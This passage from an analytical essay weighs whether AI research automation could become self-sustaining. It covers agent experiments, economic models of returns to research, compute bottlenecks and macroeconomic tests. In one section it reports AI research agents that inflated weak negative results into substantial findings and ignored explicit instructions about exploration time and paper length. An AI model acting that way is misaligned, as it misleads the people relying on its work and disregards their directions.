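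The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. As a rough estimate, if researchers choose badly in a share q of all decisions, a model would beat them in 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of decisions. This exceeds one half only when q is above 68 percent, so researchers would have to choose badly about two-thirds of the time before they did better by handing every decision to the model. A model that could identify the bad moments in advance could be useful at a much lower share, but nobody has shown that models can do this.

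### Research without a score to raise

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a score. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers, both submitted to the leading AI conference NeurIPS, for their central research questions, and gave each question to an agent. The researchers then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would any conference submission. They had spent months on that question, and the agent couldn't look up the answer because the original paper wasn't yet public.

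Other groups have cited acceptance through peer review as proof that AI can do research. Kirgis and colleagues did not use ordinary peer review because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the one that was accepted. Decisions on borderline papers are also close to random. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

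Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credit for the chips its experiments needed. Both agents did all their engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed research directions close to those the authors had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, so a lack of ideas does not explain their failure. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented the weak negative result as a substantial finding. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Dozens of rounds of AI review raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

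The agents had six days, much less than the authors had, so the rejections don't prove that people would have done better in the same time. But lack of time can't explain much of the failure, because both agents stopped with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in that company's own software, and nearly every failure recurred. The reviewers knew the papers came from AI and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since.

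This result bears on Anthropic's argument about how much human judgement matters. Anthropic grants that humans still do most of the work of choosing problems, but replies that AI seldom advances through flashes of inspiration. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. That may be true, and the agents in the two projects could do each of those steps, but they didn't recognise when an experiment was too small to settle anything. Incremental work needs that judgement as much as inspired work does, because a laboratory that scales up an idea on the basis of a bad small experiment wastes a lot of computing power.

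Even here, people gave the agents the research question. The two projects therefore tested the third stage under realistic conditions, and the agents fell short of it. The fourth stage, in which AI would choose the question, has had no comparable public test. To run one, a laboratory could let agents start some of its projects, fund them like projects that staff propose, and count after a year how many of each had improved a model.

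### Can a model with fixed weights improve itself?

Riemer and Peter object that AI cannot learn while in use or make itself smarter. If they are right, RSI is impossible in principle. A language model's abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set during training. These weights normally stay fixed when people use the model, so answering questions does not change its abilities.

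A model can improve the code around it while its own weights stay frozen. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps the versions that score better on programming tests. But people supplied the tests, and some parts of the search never change. Zhang and colleagues report that such self-improvement loops usually stop yielding gains quickly, in one case after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse.

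The better reply is that the loop can run through successive models. In Good's argument, a machine designs a better machine and doesn't need to change itself. If Claude writes the training code, prepares the data and picks the experiments for the next Claude, the next one can be smarter even though no model learned anything after its release. Riemer and Peter are right about each model, but it doesn't follow that the series can't improve itself.

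But this reply implies that the improving system is a company with its chips, data and staff, of which the model is one part, so "self" improvement is a loose description. Each round of improvement also requires a training run, which takes time and which people can refuse to start. Anyone who defends the claim this way has to show that the current model contributed to its successor and that the successor contributes more to the model after it. Giving both models the same unpublished research questions would be a fair test of the second point.

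Published examples of AI building its own successor are mostly partial. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of Luna, a smaller model, and saved researchers several weeks. Luna isn't a successor because it is the smaller model, and OpenAI claimed only that Sol helped train it. Kirgis and colleagues add that OpenAI's 81-page published document about the models doesn't mention this contribution.

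### A researcher who starts afresh each time

Bostrom's complaint that current systems lack continual learning is narrower than Riemer and Peter's, and harder to answer. After a year in a laboratory, a human researcher knows which results nobody could repeat, whose code to distrust and which ideas failed for reasons nobody wrote down. An AI agent starts each project with what it learned in training and whatever notes it can read.

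Companies can partly work around the lack of continual learning. Agents can keep notes for later agents, and a company can train the next model on records of what the last one did. Lessons from a failed experiment may still not reach the weights until the next training run. Continual learning is therefore not strictly necessary for AI to build its successor, but without it, agents depend on written records for everything they have learned since the last training run.

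The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe suggest that memory isn't the only thing missing. Those agents had criticism of their work in front of them, within a single project, and still didn't change course, so better memory might not have helped. To test how much memory matters, researchers could give one agent a series of related projects with access to its earlier notes, give a fresh agent only the last project, and compare their results on that project. If the experienced agent does no better, its notes are not giving it what a person gains from a year in a laboratory.

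### Autonomy without speed, and speed without autonomy

Suppose that a laboratory spends 90 percent of the time needed to make a new model waiting for chips to finish experiments, and the other 10 percent on human work. If AI takes over all the human work and does it instantly, a model that needs the same experiments still takes 90 percent of the old time, so the laboratory works only 1.11 times as fast. If the next model needs 20 percent more experiments and the laboratory gets no additional chips, that model takes 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as long as the last one people made, even though the research is now fully automated.

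At another laboratory, AI speeds up 95 percent of the work tenfold. People do the remaining 5 percent, choosing questions and judging results, at their old speed. By the bottleneck formula, the laboratory works about 6.9 times as fast as before, though people still make every decision that matters.

The second case resembles the future Anthropic considers most likely, in which AI does most of the development while people set the direction, and efficiency gains compound. Anthropic argues that this would hold even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because each researcher could steer far more work. Human review is already one limit, since Anthropic's staff can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, the pace depends instead on how much computing power AI systems have and how quickly they find more efficient methods.

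A rise in the Automation Index therefore does not show how fast progress is. A laboratory could reach 100 percent while running out of chips or finding each improvement much harder than the last, and another could double its pace again while staying at 26 percent.

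## Testing the claim that self-improvement will sustain itself

Progress could slow even at a laboratory that has automated all its research. Each improvement in AI gives the laboratory more research labour, but it also uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find. Without extra chips or staff, self-improvement can sustain itself only if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty. No company has tested this by holding its chips and staff constant. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has sped up 1.9-fold doesn't test it either, because Anthropic's chips and staff were growing at the time. Economists therefore estimate how fast ideas have been getting harder to find, and use a model to work out whether AI labour could grow fast enough to compensate.

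### Jones's research equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. For AI, let A be the efficiency of the software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work. If L is the amount of research labour, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from their training data. The number λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 there is no duplication, and twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the progress takes four times as many.

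With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, efficiency grows by a smaller percentage every year. Older industries show this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

AI could change the outcome by supplying the labour. If AI does all the research, L equals the amount of computing power, C, times the work that each unit of it does, A. Replacing L with C·A gives

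dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β) when the chips are fixed. So growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, put the condition in terms of the returns ratio,

r = λ/β

which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

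If there is no duplication, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. But the laboratory has twice as much AI labour as it had for the last one, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is 0.5, the laboratory needs four times the research and has twice the labour, so the doubling takes twice as long. If r is 1, research and labour both double and the time stays the same. If r is 2, the laboratory needs only 1.41 times the research, and the doubling takes about 71 percent as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

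| Returns ratio | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Efficiency reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.83 | 115% | 21 years | never |
| 1 | 100% | 10 years | never |
| 1.07 | 96% | 8.2 years | 23 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 71% | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times more efficient. A laboratory with a returns ratio (r) of 1.07 would reach that point less than two years sooner than one with a ratio of exactly 1, although only the first has a self-sustaining loop. It therefore matters a great deal how far r exceeds 1. Duplication doesn't change the threshold, but it makes each doubling closer in length to the last. With r at 2 and λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the one before, compared with 71 percent without duplication.

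Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r and the returns ratio pass 1 at the same point but generally differ elsewhere. Without duplication, returns ratios of 2 and 0.5 correspond to exponents of 1.5 and 0.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles twice while efficiency doubles three times, r is 1.5.

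The central estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess, through 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, to 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4 and consider a self-sustaining loop plausible. The individual estimates are very uncertain. For example, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), the source of the 1.2, gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The estimates are also not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden say that both their estimate and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on earlier work by Besiroglu and colleagues.

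Davidson and Houlden also model how much AI progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, and how far software is from the limits of its efficiency. Those limits determine how long an acceleration can last. If software can become only 1,000 times more efficient, ten doublings remain. With the figures in the table, a returns ratio of 1.2 would mean that software reaches its limit in a little over six years instead of ten, after which progress from software would stop.

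### Two conditions instead of one

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, a million copies of a weak model may be unable to do what one strong model can.

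Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore divides AI research into tasks. In his model, efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on the tasks AI can perform, and capability is the share of tasks AI can perform. With chips and human staff fixed, growth sustains itself only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

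Suppose AI can perform a share α of the tasks and has unlimited labour for them. The most research the laboratory can do, as a multiple of what its people could do alone, is

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, the laboratory needs every task in fixed proportions, and this is the bottleneck formula for AI that works instantly. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling is ten times the human output. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which raises the ceiling to about 370 times, because extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of human work.

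Each condition has its own returns ratio. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. These correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives a returns ratio of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can already do. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He uses human completion times for 96 METR tasks to estimate how working hours are spread over short and long tasks. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. He counts only the 46 percent of the horizon's growth that he credits to better software, because growth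 in training compute can't contribute if the number of chips is fixed. The resulting returns ratio is 3.45, far above the threshold. Even if tasks were useful only in fixed proportions, the same inputs would give about 1.35.

The assumption about task length is the weakest part of this estimate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did days of engineering without help but misjudged whether an experiment was large enough to settle a question, which may take a person ten minutes to decide. If many research tasks are short but hard for AI, a longer time horizon automates less of the research than Tadepalli calculates. He also has little data on long tasks, since he fits the spread of task lengths to the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

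### What the 49 percent means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range based on published estimates.

| Returns ratio | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The loop sustains itself in 49 percent of the simulations. Only the capability condition holds in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of a self-sustaining loop, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and the data cannot support a precise probability even if the model is right. He has greater confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its returns ratio is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

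His estimate of efficiency growth combines four figures that differ widely. He gives half the weight to the falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, which implies a 3.2-fold gain a year after allowing for better hardware. Two others, from the training of language and image models, are somewhat lower. The fourth is from Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They found that almost all of it came from changes that help more as training runs grow. Changes that didn't depend on scale produced a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period.

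With the running-cost figure alone, the returns ratio for efficiency would be 1.36, and with the last figure alone it would be about 0.1. These numbers differ partly because the researchers measured different things, so averaging them can't resolve the disagreement. The disagreement matters especially for a self-sustaining loop, which by definition has to work without more chips. If most past gains depended on larger training runs, similar gains would be much harder to get once the runs stopped growing. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed and modest level of performance, which is close to Tadepalli's average.

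Whose research is counted matters just as much. Tadepalli counts staff at the leading laboratories, but he notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. Dividing by that rate would raise the ratio above 4. The right denominator depends on how much the leading laboratories rely on outside ideas, which they don't publish.

His model leaves out several things that could change the answer in either direction. It never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks. AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, although other forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. The biggest omission that could make an explosion less likely is the computing power researchers need for experiments.

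### Whether experiments hold everything up

Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. If a laboratory's chips allow only a hundred such experiments a month, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they estimated the elasticity of substitution in two ways. When they counted all the computing power used for research, they got 2.58, which means that labour replaces computing power easily. When they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace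 computing power at all.

Suppose chips and labour start out equally important, and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while the number of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, research output grows about 330-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it only doubles, and with an elasticity of zero it doesn't grow. Whitfill and Wu's data from four companies can therefore support either side, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

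People who expect self-improvement to sustain itself can reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, and that better researchers waste fewer of them. The first point holds if a useful experiment is one that trains a model to a certain level of ability. It fails if a useful experiment has to be, say, a tenth of the size of the newest training run, because a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of experiments of that size, however efficient the software becomes.

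A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Tadepalli's appendix includes a research growth rate that weights experiments at two-thirds of research effort and labour at one-third. This weighting raises the growth rate from 0.86 to 1.15 and lowers the returns ratio for efficiency from 1.07 to 0.8. The 0.8 assumes that the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software gets more efficient. If it doesn't fall at all, better software adds only labour, and the ratio is a third of 0.8, or about 0.27. The calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, which is between the two values that Whitfill and Wu found. Efficiency growth is uncertain enough that the true ratio could still be above the threshold if the estimate is 0.8, but an estimate of 0.27 would have to be off by much more.

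The need to run experiments is therefore the best reason to doubt that the loop would sustain itself on today's chips. It doesn't rule that out, because nobody knows how small an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer. Well-designed small experiments might get around the limit, and AI may become better than people at designing them.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress is heading once AI has taken over more and more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, also ask how strong the loop is now. In their basic model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the links gives the strength of this loop, and progress accelerates by itself if

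direct effect + (algorithms to capability × capability to new algorithms) > 1

where the direct effect is how existing algorithms help or hinder the search for new ones. For example, if the direct effect is 0.3 and the two links are 0.5 and 1.2, the total is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and the growth rate falls over time. If AI then becomes more useful in research and the last link strengthens to 1.6, the total reaches 1.1 and progress accelerates, although nothing else has changed.

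Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that for self-improvement to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, a rate that doubles research productivity every five points. They estimate that the gain since coding agents appeared has been about 9 percent per point, which doubles productivity every eight points, so they judge that self-improvement is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

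The 9 percent comes from engineers' reports of their own gains, so it is too high if they have become more enthusiastic over time. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return to extra capability has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in research notes published by METR (2026). They are least sure of the link from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

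One of those possibilities is that AI improves at only part of the research. A model might become very good at making training code faster, where a program can measure each improvement, without getting better at devising new architectures or finding better data. The loop would look strong while there was still plenty of code to speed up, then weaken when those gains ran out. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up on its training-code test could reflect either this narrow improvement or a broader one.

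The findings of Cunningham and colleagues are compatible with Tadepalli's. Better AI raises total research output only a little while people still do most of the important research, but the same gain in AI could raise it much more once AI does most of the work. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself in 2026 may therefore pass the threshold later, and a company that measured only the loop's present strength would get little warning.

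### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In Tadepalli's model, if acceleration sustains itself, efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from the form of the equation, which raises efficiency, A, to a fixed power. If efficiency instead improves at a rate proportional to A·log(A), it follows the same kind of curve as Kurzweil's law, so its growth rate keeps rising but it never reaches infinity. A quantity that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after also stays finite if the pattern continues.

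The A·log(A) form could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had already preferred this form to the equations that reach infinity. Kurzweil found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. Ord grants that the form is a narrow case in equations where improvement is continuous, and that slightly more duplication or difficulty could remove the effect.

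Ord's stronger argument is that improvement happens in separate steps. A laboratory has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, even one second, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so growth can't reach infinity by any date, however large the improvements are.

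Singular growth requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. Times of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on add up to about 1.64 years, so infinitely many generations would fit into that period. The size of each improvement matters little, because adding the same fixed amount of capability in every generation is enough for singular growth if the times shrink fast enough and capability has no ceiling.

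In Solomonoff's example, AI chip designers double chip speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. If factories need at least six months to produce each new generation, the designers finish their fourth doubling at the end of year four and add one every six months after that. After ten years they have doubled the speed 16 times, a gain of about 65,000-fold, compared with 32-fold at the original pace of one doubling every two years. So even a modest minimum time per generation prevents the singularity, but the chips still end up some 2,000 times faster than they would have been without the self-improvement loop.

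The minimum time for one cycle differs greatly between the loops in AI research. Ord estimates that a model can redesign the software around it in seconds, while a better method of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Eth and Davidson considered AI that keeps shortening its own training, but they don't suggest this could continue indefinitely.

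Ord thinks growth could plausibly start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens each round of improvement, settle into a much faster exponential when rounds stop getting shorter, and then level off. Someone who measured the returns ratio during the accelerating phase would find it above 1 and might wrongly forecast a singularity. More generally, Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the growth equation, because weak growth can later become strong, and the reverse. A measured ratio above 1 is still some evidence for a self-sustaining loop, though limited.

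The choice of measure can also create a singularity that is only an artefact of the scale. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but, as Ord points out, that model might still be unable to learn from experience or do original work.

### The measurements that would help most

In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether self-improvement sustains itself, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Self-improvement never sustains itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. A better estimate of how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none of the uncertainty, although that is the trend people cite most often.

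Cunningham and colleagues also list efficiency growth inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns. A company could measure it by using its current methods to train a model that matches last year's, then reporting how much less computing power that took. Repeating this with small and large models would show how much of the gain depends on scale, the point on which existing estimates disagree most. The company would also have to report how much less computing power it now needs to run a model of fixed ability, because that determines how many AI researchers its chips can run.

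Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so his ranking doesn't cover the value of better data on them. One test would be to give some research teams twice as many chips and others twice as much AI labour, then compare what they discover. It would cost less to look at how companies divide their computing power between running AI researchers and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish this split, along with their spending on staff and data. If companies put a growing share of their research budget into experiments as AI labour gets cheaper, experiments are probably becoming the bottleneck. If the share going to AI labour rises instead, labour is probably replacing experiments.

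Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would provide evidence about the link they are least sure of. Ord wants companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, to show whether AI is still shortening the loop. If the times stop falling while each generation keeps improving by the same percentage, growth will be only exponential, even if the returns ratio was well above 1 the year before.

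## Testing the claim that the economy is being transformed

AI companies publish few figures on their own efficiency, but statistical agencies regularly report national output, wages and employment. Outsiders can therefore test the claim that AI is transforming the economy without relying on the companies. The usual difficulty is that the person making the claim hasn't said how much growth would count as a transformation.

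### How much growth would count

Official forecasts show little sign of a transformation. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project American growth of under 2 percent a year for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs expects just over 2. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Gad Levanon is more hopeful and expects 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

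In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider annual economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they think even that would be massive. They contrast it with Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent and Aschenbrenner's of 30 percent or more. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) sets the threshold for a singularity at 20 percent.

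These rates are easier to compare as doubling times. If output grows at an annual rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Time to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Close to the official forecasts | 35 years | 1.2 times |
| 2.5% | Half a point more | 28 years | 1.3 times |
| 4.5% | Middle of Moll and Imas's baseline | 16 years | 1.6 times |
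| 10% | Amodei's lower figure | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 15% | Amodei's upper figure | 5 years | 4 times |
| 20% | Nordhaus's threshold | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner's figure, often called explosive growth | 2.6 years | 14 times |

Even the last row shows exponential growth, not singular growth. The figures in every row are for a decade of growth at a constant rate, but a forecast of "15 percent growth" may refer to a single year.

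Vaguer forecasts are easier to misunderstand. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings over the decade would require only 15 percent a year.

A dollar forecast of GDP needs an assumption about inflation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Reaching that figure from about $32 trillion in 2026 would require growth of roughly 8 percent a year. If Clark's figure is not adjusted for inflation and prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, real growth would be under 6 percent, well short of Nordhaus's threshold.

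### Nordhaus's tests

Nobody would need a special test to notice growth of 20 percent. Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear earlier, using a model in which labour and information capital, such as computers and software, produce all output. In this model

growth of output = α × (growth in the amount of capital + growth in its quality) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of national income. Suppose the labour force is constant, while the amount and quality of capital together grow by 15 percent a year. If capital earns 40 percent of income, output grows by 6 percent. If capital earns 80 percent, output grows by 12 percent, and the extra output pays for more capital, which speeds growth up again.

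Capital's share of income rises in the model only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Firms then replace so much labour with improving machines that the machines take a growing part of income. If the elasticity is below one, labour becomes the scarce input and holds growth down. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth rises past the top of the chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens although the rate of innovation never changes. Output stays finite, as it does on Kurzweil's curve.

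Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data.

| What to measure | Why it should move before growth explodes | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | It must exceed one for capital's share to keep rising | Close to one, so ambiguous |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Better machines get more output from the same inputs | Peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 |
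| Capital's share of income | Income shifts to machines as they replace labour | Rising by almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital stock relative to output, adjusted for quality | Capital accumulates ever faster than output grows | Falling slowly since 1960, and nearly flat at the end |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Firms invest more in the capital that improves fastest | Rising, especially through software and other intellectual property |
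| Productivity in industries that use information technology but don't make it | Gains that official figures miss in the technology itself should appear among its users | No broad acceleration |

He counted the two rising shares as weakly positive and three of the other results as negative. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of the capital stock.

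Nordhaus also tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest, which would lead the fastest-improving industries to dominate the economy. He compared prices and spending in 89 categories going back to 1929 and found a slight shift towards products that improve slowly, which reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a shift towards fast-improving products would have pointed to faster growth without a singularity.

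Nordhaus's data stop around 2015, before today's AI systems existed. His projected dates also assume that each trend continues in a straight line, while people who expect a singularity think the trends will speed up. Repeating the tests every year is therefore more useful than treating them as a forecast for 2100.

The elasticity test may also be too strict. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, well below one. Growth still reaches 15 percent in its most extreme scenario, because AI takes over more and more tasks from people. Capital's share rises by about four points a year, compared with the half point that Nordhaus measured. An economy could therefore fail the elasticity test and still accelerate sharply, but Nordhaus's test of capital's share would show the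 change within a year or two.

### What interest rates would show

Investors have money at stake on future growth, so their expectations may show up in prices before growth itself changes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow and spend now. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save. Either way, savers demand a higher return. The standard equation is

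r = ρ + γ·g

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ says how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The term ρ stands for impatience and includes the yearly risk of not being alive to spend the money.

With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 15 percent gives a rate of 16 percent. If investors expected 15 percent growth in only ten of the next thirty years and 2 percent in the rest, the average interest rate over the period would still be about 7.3 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 10 percent would raise the interest rate almost as much as an increase in expected growth from 2 to 15 percent.

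Interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come. The test measures what investors believe, so it is only as reliable as their judgement. An investor who thinks the market is wrong can bet on higher rates, but may run out of money in the years before being proved right.

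A more basic objection is that national growth need not make the typical saver richer. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher. Workers who expected this would have little extra future income to borrow against, and fear of losing their jobs might lead them to save more, which would push interest rates down. The net return to capital in that scenario rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, far less than the equation implies. Korinek and colleagues don't model people's saving decisions, so the rise could be larger.

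Nordhaus writes that real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates, which seems at odds with his own model, where capital becomes ever more productive. Economists disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect of faster growth on interest rates, so low rates are only moderate evidence against a coming transformation.

High interest rates can also have ordinary causes. In December 2026, most economists at large Wall Street firms expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate two or three times within four months to fight inflation, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). Such a rise would be weak evidence about growth in the 2030s.

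*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) proposes looking at share prices as well. If investors expected transformative AI, shares in companies that own it or supply what it needs should become expensive, and shares in companies whose work it can replace should become cheap. That pattern would help show whether AI or inflation was causing high interest rates. It wouldn't show how much growth investors expect, because AI companies could also take customers from rivals without making the economy much larger.

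### The American economy in late 2026

The Business Times collected forecasts that American growth will be 2.6 percent in 2026 and between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027. At 2.6 percent, output doubles in 27 years. That is healthy but well within the historical range, so total output does not support the claim that AI is *already* transforming the economy.

Productivity is harder to measure because the figures are revised after publication. Official revisions removed about 403,000 jobs from American payroll growth in 2025 while output held up, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI had begun to raise productivity. But there are about 160 million payroll jobs, so the revision by itself raises estimated output per worker by only 0.25%. A change that small could have many causes, and a further revision could remove it.

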